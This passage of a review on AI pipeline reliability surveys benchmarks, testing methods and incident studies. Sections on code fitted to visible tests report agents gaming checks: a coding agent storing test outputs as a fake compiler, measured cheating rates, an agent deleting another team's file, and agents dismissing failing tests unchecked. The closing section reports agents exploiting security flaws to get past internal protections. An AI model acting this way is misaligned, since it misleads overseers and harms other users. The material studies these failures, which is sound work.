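The 270 model calls covered only nine substances, too few to show whether the vote is better or worse than the best model. Repeating runs added little information, because Qwen's 30 failures were all ten runs on each of three substances, and Gemini's failures all came from one substance.

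The vote itself can also go wrong, for example if the code that compares the answers has a fault. If this happens with probability $v$, and at least two models are wrong with probability $q$, the whole step fails with probability

$$v + (1-v)\,q$$

Extra models can reduce $q$, but the failure rate never falls below $v$. The researchers assumed that 80% of the substances in use would have several hazard statements. With the observed error rates, $q$ is about 3.5% if the models fail independently. If the voting step itself malfunctions 5% of the time, one of several assumed values the researchers tried, the total failure rate is 8.3%, slightly worse than the 8.1% for Gemini alone.

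### Fifteen models under repetition, faults and rewording

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran a much broader test of agents, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, and a program checks whether it has left the booking database in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

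Each agent faced the tasks under four conditions:

- Repetition: the agent did each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.
- Rewording: GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of each task, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
- Tool faults: a program triggered faults such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of calls to tools.
- Changed interfaces: tools used different field names and formats, so that "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

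For repetition, the team calculated outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is

$$(2s - 1)^2$$

Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. A task with four successes in five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, and one with three successes scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the measure is meant to separate consistency from ability. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average, not 0.

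Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with the original accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_0$:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

A fall from 80% to 72% gives a score of 0.9. The score uses averages, so newly solved tasks can hide newly failed ones. On τ-bench, each task is almost 4% of the total, so small differences between agents are uncertain.

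Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

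### Why agents coped with faults but not with rewording

Most agents did nearly as well when tools failed or tool interfaces changed. Rewording the task hurt some models' performance much more than others', especially on GAIA. This is surprising because a broken tool seems a more serious problem than a casually worded request.

This is partly because the faults were easy to recognise. About 90% were explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection, after which an agent can try again. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty responses. None was a plausible but wrong value, the kind of error most likely to pass through a pipeline unnoticed.

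The test was also milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the published code, the program that triggers a fault then retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three attempts fail:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

Only about 2% of calls therefore reached the agent as failures. An agent that made 20 calls would have had about a one in three chance of encountering any fault.

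The interface results apply to models that can read the new field names and formats. Ordinary code usually cannot read them, so in a pipeline that combines code and models, the code may be more brittle.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that the benchmarks differ in how rewording a request can affect an agent. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so it often makes the same booking even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead to a different web search, and each later step then builds on the results. An agent that seems robust to rewording on a narrow task may therefore be less robust when it has more freedom.

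Some rewordings may also have lost information. In one example, which used a stronger setting than the main results, a traveller's three checked bags became three bags "with me". That could mean hand luggage, so failing to book checked bags would not have been entirely the agent's error.

The team also asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but this did not always help identify individual failures. On τ-bench, only the ratings of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were even modestly useful for deciding which tasks to leave to a person. The most common violation of the airline's rules, as judged by GPT-4o, was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

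### Whether reliability simply follows from capability

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, like the two hypothetical models in the programming tests. A builder can assign a person the tasks that an agent always fails, but cannot do this when the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would not need the separate measurement, since an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

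How far the objection holds depends on the agent's accuracy. Under the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$. At 60% accuracy, this minimum is only 0.04, so the agent might be very consistent or hardly consistent at all. At 95%, the minimum is 0.81, so measuring consistency separately adds much less information.

A high benchmark score does not guarantee any minimum robustness. An agent could solve every task in a benchmark and still fail when a customer words a request differently or a tool's output changes, because the benchmark contains no such cases. Larger models were generally more robust and better calibrated than smaller ones, which supports the objection, but they were often less consistent, which counts against it.

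### Where a change grows or switches the path

The Princeton scores are based on final results, so they do not show which step turned a small change into a failure. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow, presents a method that compares two runs of a pipeline and measures how much the output of each step differs. For a category, such as the type of request, the distance is 0 if the two runs agree and 1 if they do not. For retrieved documents, the distance is the fraction of distinct documents that only one of the runs retrieved. If each run retrieves 20 documents and 15 are the same, there are 25 distinct documents, so the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4.

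The sensitivity of a connection from step $i$ to step $j$ is the average ratio of the two distances:

$$\sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d_j}{d_i}\right]$$

If a search query changes by 0.2 and the retrieved documents change by 0.5, the ratio is 2.5 and the connection amplifies the change. A ratio below 1 means the connection reduces it. Multiplying the ratios along a path gives an estimate of the whole path's sensitivity.

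Nilayam and Nayak applied this to two assistants that businesses were already using. One of them has steps that rewrite the user's question, retrieve documents, and classify the user's message, along with a planner that decides what to do next and a composer that writes the reply. The sensitivity from the classification to the planner was 0.857, and from the planner to the composer 1.069. The product of these is 0.916, close to the 0.879 they measured for the whole path.

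Average sensitivity can hide rare but large effects. Between the rewritten question and the retrieved documents, the average was 1.13 but the median was 0.65. Most changes shrank at this point while a few grew, and the largest ratios in the system were about 7. Changing one word of a query sometimes brought back different documents.

A small change can also switch the pipeline to a different path, for example by making it skip a search. When the researchers ran the same question again, the path differed in 12.9% of comparisons, even at temperature 0. It differed in 37.5% after they changed the instructions for the rewriting step, and in 36.5% after they changed only the label for the type of message.

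These similar rates had different causes. The new rewriting instructions changed which documents the system retrieved. The planner's output then changed by a distance of only 0.01, but one category in it flipped and sent the task down another path. The new label changed the planner's output by 0.27 and the reply by 0.53. A builder who looked only at the final replies could not have told these cases apart. In the invoice pipeline, a single field that marks a document as an invoice or a credit note could also switch the path, so it deserves more testing than its size suggests.

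The researchers also estimated that the rewritten question must change by a distance of about 0.25 before the path switches. But they tested few changes below 0.4, so smaller ones may also be enough.

A pipeline's structure also affects its sensitivity. Nilayam and Nayak tested a public question-answering system that always runs the same five steps in order. Differences in its first search query more than tripled by the second query, but most of the difference in the documents given to the final step did not carry over to its output (a sensitivity of 0.28).

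QUIVER measures change, and a different path may lead to an equally good reply, so none of these figures is a failure rate. They are more useful for deciding where to place a check and which later steps to test again after editing an earlier one. The method can also compare a step's outputs in use with the examples in its test set, which may show that a component passed its tests on inputs it no longer receives.

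### Corrupted intermediate steps

Researchers can test whether a model notices an error in earlier work by inserting one. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They compared results for correct beginnings with results for five kinds of altered ones, using 100 problems for each kind. The models ranged from Ministral 3B to large ones such as GPT-5.2.

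| Alteration | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 50–60% in small models, much less in large ones |
| Different unit | 240 minutes given as 14,400 seconds | Over 5% even in mid-sized models |
| False claim by the problem's author | "thinks 3/4*4000 = -8528" | About 10% in small models |
| Missing steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | About 10% in small models |
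| Unnecessary steps | Remarks about birth years and favourite numbers | 0–6%, even in the smallest models |

Large models thus often recovered from a wrong calculation, but they had two advantages that a pipeline component may lack. They still had the original problem, so they could redo the calculation, whereas payment code that receives only a total has nothing to check it against. Many of the errors were also obvious. A negative volume of water is easier to reject than an invoice total with two digits swapped, which looks normal.

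The results for units are more worrying for pipelines because the altered value was still correct. A model only had to notice that the figure was in seconds and convert it to the hours the question asked for. The same problem arises when one step starts returning cents and the next expects euros. If a separate field states the unit and ordinary code checks it, a model doesn't have to notice the change.

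In the test with missing steps, the model had to give the answer immediately, so some of the loss may reflect difficulty doing several calculations at once rather than a failure to notice the gap.

### One model, two set-ups

The software around a model can affect its results as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal for itself. A program called a harness shows the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls what information the model keeps from earlier turns.

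OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with a specially adapted set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Memory is one likely reason. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns and turned on compaction, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

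Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are valid, but each measures the model together with a particular harness. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies' models, while the adapted one shows what Astra can do with software designed for it. A change in what a business's pipeline passes from one step to the next is therefore as good a reason to retest as a new prompt or model. The Princeton results have the same limitation, because Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark.

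## Tests of pipeline code written by AI

Ordinary code connects the models in a pipeline, and coding agents now write much of it. A coding agent is a model that writes code, tests it and revises it until it passes. The finished code can still be brittle. For example, a date parser tested on five examples may misread an ambiguous date if none of the five included one.

### A function that passes its sample

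Suppose one of the company's branches sends a weekly file of invoices, and a coding agent writes this Python function to add up the amounts due:

```python
def total_due(csv_text):
    total = 0.0
    for line in csv_text.splitlines()[1:]:
        fields = line.split(",")
        total += float(fields[2])
    return total
```

The function skips the heading line, splits every other line at the commas and adds up the third field (Python counts from 0). The agent checks it on a sample file:

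```
supplier,currency,total,tax
Acme,EUR,120.00,20.00
Bolt,EUR,60.00,10.00
```

The result is 180.0, which is correct. Three small changes to the file make the function fail.

| Change to the file | What the function does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's total is empty | Stops with an error | The row goes to a clerk |
| Bolt's currency is USD | Returns 180.0 | Separate totals of €120 and $60 |
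| The total and tax columns swap places, along with their headings | Returns 30.0 | Returns 180.0 |

The empty field is the least dangerous of these because someone will notice the error. If the agent removed the error by treating empty fields as zero, the function would return 60.0 without warning.

The sample file could not reveal these faults because its third column is headed "total" and every amount is in euros. Code that looks up the heading and keeps currencies apart would give the same answer as this function. Ten more files of the same kind would not help, for the same reason that more ordinary invoices cannot show which rule a model has learned.

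### Adding tests to code that had already passed

Researchers can measure how much wrong code a set of tests misses by running more tests on the code that passed. EvalPlus, an early example from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), generates extra inputs for HumanEval's short programming problems, both by asking a language model for them and by altering existing inputs. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, this made the test set 81 times larger and cut pass rates by 13.6–15.3% on average.

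Later studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. The agent submits a patch (a set of changes to a project's code), which must pass tests from the project. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 of these tasks, then retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025.

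The team strengthened the tests in two steps. GPT-5 first wrote new tests for each task, including some for relevant lines of code that no test had yet run. It then wrote incorrect patches that looked plausible and passed the existing tests, and the team added tests to reject them. A test can run a faulty line without checking whether the result is right, and the tests for the extra lines increased the number of tasks with a newly rejected patch only from 190 to 198. The tests written to reject the incorrect patches increased it to 251.

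The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the average loss was 14.6 points. In one task, a database tool had to send a password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so it passed 25 patches that would fail if someone stored the password as a number. Of 100 rejected patches the researchers examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

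Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that when a patch behaves differently from the reference solution, someone still has to check what the original request required. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. Even without those tasks, the tests reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

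*SWE-Gate* (2026) tested whether agents using four different models followed additional constraints given with the task. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke at least one constraint. GPT-5.5's successes fell from 227 to 160 when the constraints also counted.

A builder can use the same idea on a smaller scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends writing plausible wrong solutions, such as one that handles only the common case, and keeping the tests that reject them. The function above would work well as a wrong solution for `total_due`.

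### Tests that agents write for themselves

An AI agent often writes the tests as well as the code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on building 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. Each stage extended the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never learned the results.

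The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%.

The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether the code was right. When an agent's last test passed, the hidden tests of the new behaviour also passed in 52.7% of stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. About 71% of apparent successes were real when the previous stage was correct, but only 24.5% were when it had failed, because the agents seldom went back to check their earlier work. When an agent's last test failed, the agent usually dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or older than them, and rarely checked whether this was true.

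The hidden tests were mostly fair. The first author examined 60 stages where the agent's own tests passed and seemed to cover every requirement, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied the behaviour the agent got wrong. In the other 14, the agent could have inferred it from the existing code.

Running a project's existing tests is more useful if the agent picks the right ones. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 runs in which a Qwen3.6-27B agent's code had passed a test the agent chose. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests in 72% of runs where it had run the file or module containing them, compared with 60% where it had run other tests from the project.

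### Data that arrives late, twice or in a new layout

Pipeline code often runs every day on new data, so a single successful run is weak evidence that it works. In *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026), 11 models wrote scripts that update a table, such as daily revenue, whenever a batch of records arrives. Each model tried each of the 40 tasks five times, and could revise a script twice after seeing its errors on a fixed set of data.

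Kothari then ran the finished scripts on the same records, but delivered some late, twice, out of order or again after a crash. None of this should affect the final table:

$$\text{table after any delivery} = \text{table calculated once from the complete records}$$

A script fails silently if it finishes without an error but breaks this rule. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Passed the fixed test | Silent failures among scripts that passed |
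|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 48.2% |
| Codestral | 86.0% | 79.2% |

One script checked whether each sale was already in the stored history before adding it. This worked when a duplicate arrived in a later batch. But when both copies arrived in the same batch, neither was in the history yet, so the script added both and reported revenue of 675 instead of 425.

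Some scripts had a simpler fault and could not handle several batches even in the right order. Excluding these scripts lowers the failure rate for eight of the 11 models, by up to 16 points. Kothari also wrote all the tasks to test delivery problems, so the rates don't apply to data pipelines in general.

A one-paragraph warning about late and repeated data eliminated the observed silent failures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but with only 40 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the warning cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9.0% to 37.0%, which is still an improvement in a payment system. Many of its scripts now had a rule against duplicate records that made them crash when a duplicate arrived.

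People make these mistakes too. Four data engineers wrote 19 scripts for five of the tasks. Their silent failure rate was 57%, which was within the models' range on those tasks. The sample is too small for a closer comparison.

Only two ArrivalBench tasks involved added columns, and the scripts that failed on them crashed instead of giving wrong results. *Schema-Agnostic Process Trace Construction* (2026) tested changed layouts more directly, using software that reconstructs business processes from database tables. With 30% of the attributes swapped and 15% of the timestamps missing, a version with fixed rules kept 49% of its original score, while a version designed to work with any table layout kept 83%. The experiment used artificial data and did not compare AI-written code with human-written code.

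Checks on incoming data can catch malformed records before the code processes them. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), researchers planted 16 faults in a data pipeline. A small hand-written set of checks caught 7 of them, including all four faults in record keys, but missed all six that concerned the meaning or permitted range of a value. Larger sets caught all 16, whether people or a language model had written the additional checks.

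### Code fitted to the visible tests

These failures can all be mistakes in code that attempts the task but misses a case. An agent can also write code that only detects the test. For example, `total_due` might return 180.0 whenever the file contains "Acme". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and describes a subtler case where an agent added a condition to a date library to suit the settings used in a visible test.

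Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found an extreme example in *SpecBench*. They had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked them in combination. One task was to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a computer. The agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt, a real compiler, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the search chose the table for its higher visible score.

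Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking, or satisfying a check without doing the intended task, by the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. But when they inspected the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) looks for values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers that could not work on other inputs, and does not treat a gap alone as evidence of cheating.

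In SpecBench, adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but adding more visible tests for the compiler widened its gap by 25 points.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which current agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (interval 1.2% to 7.8%) and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

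These rates cover much more than code fitted to tests, because the tracker also counts tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries as cheating. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The rates are therefore a rough guide to how readily an agent takes improper shortcuts, but they don't measure how many of its parsers contain memorised answers. A low rate also doesn't mean that an agent makes few honest mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to complete about half of the features in FeatureArc, although FeatureArc's tasks are very different from the tracker's.

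An agent's instructions and what it sees its teammates do also affect how often it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated when it had been accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company that uses several coding agents should therefore keep some tests hidden and remove rejected cheats from the agents' shared records.

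### Testing a rule on many generated inputs

Property-based testing can find many faults that a few examples miss. The builder states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. One rule for `total_due` is that the order of the columns should not matter:

$$f(\text{file}) = f(\text{the same file with its columns rearranged})$$

The program might create a thousand files with random amounts, rearrange the columns and headings of each, and compare the function's results before and after the change. It would quickly find a file for which the function adds up the tax, without anyone working out the correct total. Many tools then simplify the failing input, perhaps to a single invoice, to make the fault easier to see. Metamorphic testing applies similar rules to models.

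Another rule, that the result should equal the exact sum of the amounts in cents, exposes a further fault. Python's ordinary decimal numbers are slightly inexact, so for invoices of 0.10 and 0.20 the function returns 0.30000000000000004. This error did not appear in the sample because the amounts there were round.

The generated inputs still reflect the builder's assumptions. If every generated file is in euros, a million files will not reveal the currency fault.

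A coding agent can also write the rules, as in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025). *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes how that agent works. The agent looks for rules in a program's code, comments and documentation, and in code that calls the program. It then writes and runs a test for each rule. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure is repeatable, whether the input could occur in real use, and whether the program is meant to follow the rule.

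The agent reported 984 likely bugs. The researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest, and judged 28 to be real. The share of real bugs among all 984 may be lower, so a person needs to review such reports.

An agent that takes its rules from faulty code may restate the fault as a rule. It might conclude from `total_due` that the function should add up the third column, and every test of that rule would miss the column problem. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) instead derives rules from a specification.

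### Proof for every input, and its limits

Even a million generated inputs can miss a fault that affects only a few values. A formal proof covers every input within stated bounds. For a function $f$, it establishes a statement of the form

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } D,\quad P(x, f(x)) \text{ is true}$$

Here $D$ is the set of permitted inputs, and $P$ is the specification, a precise statement of how the output must relate to the input. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so a builder doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote it.

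Such proofs have long taken too much human work to be practical for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verification took about 3 person-years for the CompCert compiler and about 20 for seL4, the core of an operating system. A model that can write the proofs could make them practical for more software.

A proof covers only the property and inputs specified in it. Suppose a builder repaired `total_due` and proved that no file of up to 1,000 lines could make it crash. The proof would not cover longer files. It also would not show that the totals are correct, since a function that always returns zero would not crash either.

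The specification can also be wrong. Someone could prove that, apart from rounding, `total_due` returns the sum of the third column whenever that column contains only numbers. The proof would still hold if the columns changed places, but the company would pay the wrong amount. A person has to compare the specification with what the company needs, much as they would review a test's expected answers.

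When a pipeline includes a model, a proof can cover the code around it. A builder might prove that the code never schedules a payment unless the model has returned a positive total, a known currency and the document type "invoice". But no one has a mathematical definition of the correct total for every possible scan, so the builder cannot prove that the model reads every scan correctly. If the model labels a credit note as an invoice, the code can satisfy its specification and still pay the supplier.

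## Records of failures in deployed systems

Experiments show how components fail under conditions that researchers choose. Bug reports, incident logs, interviews and legal cases show which failures people encountered in practice, including some that nobody had thought to test. These records leave out failures that nobody noticed or reported.

### 705 failures of open models

People who download open models and run them on their own computers often report problems on GitHub, a website where developers share code. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 5,302 reports about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models up to April 2025. They kept the 2,176 that contained words such as "error", "crash" and "incorrect". Two researchers then removed feature requests, general questions and duplicates, which left 1,180. After reading the full discussions, they confirmed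 705 failures, 449 of them in Qwen models.

Two members of a team of six independently coded each failure's symptom and cause. The team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 95% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.92. The team's kappa was above 0.92, so the coders interpreted the reports in much the same way. Both could be wrong about a cause, though, because they relied on the same discussion.

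The table shows the causes of crashes, wrong outputs and all failures. The total includes 35 cases where the model froze or ran too slowly.

| Cause | Crashes (431) | Wrong output (239) | All failures (705) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, such as incompatible libraries or too little memory | 53% | 29% | 45% |
| User's configuration or usage | 24% | 29% | 26% |
| Damaged files or problems with number formats | 11% | 15% | 12% |
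| Software defects | 8% | 26% | 14% |
| Unknown | 4% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that the environment, configuration and deployment cause users more trouble than flaws in the models do. The first two rows account for 71% of the failures.

This doesn't mean the models rarely give wrong answers. None of the main categories covers a wrong rule learned in training, and "software defects" refers to faults in code, such as the code that splits text into tokens. Most of the wrong outputs were also easy to spot, since 140 of the 239 were meaningless or repetitive text. Someone who received a believable but wrong invoice total might not notice the error, and would have little reason to report it to the model's developers if they did.

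The study does identify causes that prompt experiments would miss. In one case, a model produced malformed output because its updated tokenizer was incompatible with the software running the model. Another 66 failures involved numerical problems, many of them related to quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing the software that runs a model is therefore another reason to retest the component.

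Wrong output made up 14.0% of the reports about Llama 2 and 29.4% of those about Llama 3. But the total number of reports fell by 68% from Llama 2 to Llama 3, so the number about wrong output fell by about a third. Comparing the models' reliability would also require knowing how much people used each one.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare how engineers detected incidents in generative AI services and in other cloud services. They then labelled a smaller set of severe AI incidents by hand.

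About half of the severe incidents (49.8%) involved slow or unavailable services, and 35.7% were failures to deploy models or other resources. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned a poor response or a content filter malfunctioned. Infrastructure caused 27.2% of the incidents and configuration 24.5%, so here too about half of the failures came from the system around the model. Code bugs caused another 21.5%.

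The researchers coded the incidents several times and reported the round with the highest agreement, so their kappa of 0.93 for causes is probably too high. They also included only incidents with a detailed explanation of the cause, which may have excluded the most puzzling failures.

People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. One reason may be that many of the AI services were still in development or preview. But monitors mostly track things like failed requests and response times, so they can miss a fast reply with the wrong content, and users often reported such incidents.

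### Faults in software for agents

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied 385 faults, selected from 13,602 reports and code changes in 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. Mismatched data formats caused the most faults (28.0%), for example when a model's loosely structured output reached code with strict requirements. Changes in software the projects relied on caused 21.9%, and unstable interfaces to models caused 11.6%.

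Some of these faults appeared only with unusual inputs. One program could not download projects whose file names contained Cyrillic letters, and another failed on spreadsheet files with very large fields. Incorrect times usually came from faulty conversions between date formats, like the invoice reader's problem with 03/04/2026.

The two studies of open-source software report different results partly because they count different things. Shah and colleagues excluded user mistakes, such as incorrect setup, while Yu, Wang and colleagues attributed about a quarter of failures to users' configuration and usage. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) is narrower still and includes only bugs with a confirmed fix in the main software, so it would omit failures that developers could not reproduce or repair.

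Shah and colleagues also asked 145 practitioners about their list of faults, and 83.8% said it covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding failures of meaning and of coordination between agents, which are harder to find in bug reports because the software may keep running when they occur.

### What teams with deployed agents report

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents in regular use or pilot projects. Reliability was the main difficulty in development. Seven of the interviewed teams lacked adequate tests and relied on expert review while they built their own. Five found that errors increased as tasks became more complex, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data.

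Most teams limited what their agents could do. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of those who answered a question about evaluation used human checks. Some agents could only read data, and others worked in a separate test environment until their output passed checks. A low number of serious incidents in such systems would not show that the same agents could safely work alone.

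A newer model may be better on average but worse in an existing pipeline. At least one team described in the interviews kept an old model running alongside a new one because the upgrade could break parts of its system that depended on the old model's behaviour.

Feedback can be slow. Teams using agents for insurance work might learn of an error only after it causes a financial loss or delays approval of a patient's treatment. The interviewed teams' agents also worked well enough to have users, so the study provides little information about projects that companies abandoned.

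Newer accounts describe similar precautions. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) reviewed examples from banks, utilities and manufacturers in November and warned that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves. For example, an agent at Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, is claimed to have cut a diagnostic task from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. The figure doesn't measure how many diagnoses were right.

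*The "silent failures" hiding in AI agent teams* (Kleinman, 2026) describes how a team of agents can fail even if each does its job correctly. The experiments on pipelines support this, but the article is an advertisement paid for by Outshift, part of Cisco. Panellists in a webinar described in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) also warned of silent failures, including errors that arise when the meaning of data gradually changes.

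*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Organisations that cannot measure this quality can record crashes but have no reliable count of wrong diagnoses.

### Classifying traces of failed runs

A trace, the record of messages and actions in an agent's run, can show errors that are not visible in the final result. Most large collections of traces come from test tasks rather than everyday business use, so they fall between experiments and field records.

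MAST, a widely used 2025 classification from the University of California, Berkeley, divides failures in teams of agents into 14 modes, such as stopping too early or failing to ask for clarification. Three people who independently labelled 15 traces agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and uses 26 detailed labels. Its researchers drew random samples to see how many traces someone would need to read to find every label. A sample of 50 contained every broad category and, on average, 81% of the detailed labels. That share rose to 95% with 500 traces and 99% with 2,000. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest failures.

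A company could therefore learn the main kinds of failure from a few dozen traces but would probably miss some rare ones. The percentages also cover only labels found in the 3,211 runs, so they leave out any failure that never occurred in those runs.

Labeling a behavior in a failed run does not establish that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that when researchers applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in more than half of both its successful and failed runs. Poor checking of results was a much better predictor of failure, but someone who looked only at the failed runs might have blamed the repetition.

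It can also be hard to identify failed runs and their causes. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), teams of agents often finish with a wrong result but no error message. Different model judges sometimes gave different causes for the same failure, even with access to the correct answer.

### Named incidents and unusual inputs

The best-known incidents mostly involved ordinary inputs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the dispute over the airline's chatbot, the customer had asked about bereavement fares, a normal question for an airline that its tests could have included. Pan, Hong and Xie classify the chatbot's error mainly as a failure of a technical component.

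They classify a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government the same way. It contained references to works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court, apparently generated by AI. Again, there is no sign that an unusual input caused the errors. Checking each reference against its source would have exposed them, so both the model and the review process failed.

A third case involves agents' actions rather than their answers. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses OpenAI's account of security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents pursuing their goals used previously unknown security flaws to get around internal protections. Testing reworded versions of the task would not necessarily have revealed that the agents would use this unexpected method or that the protections could be defeated.

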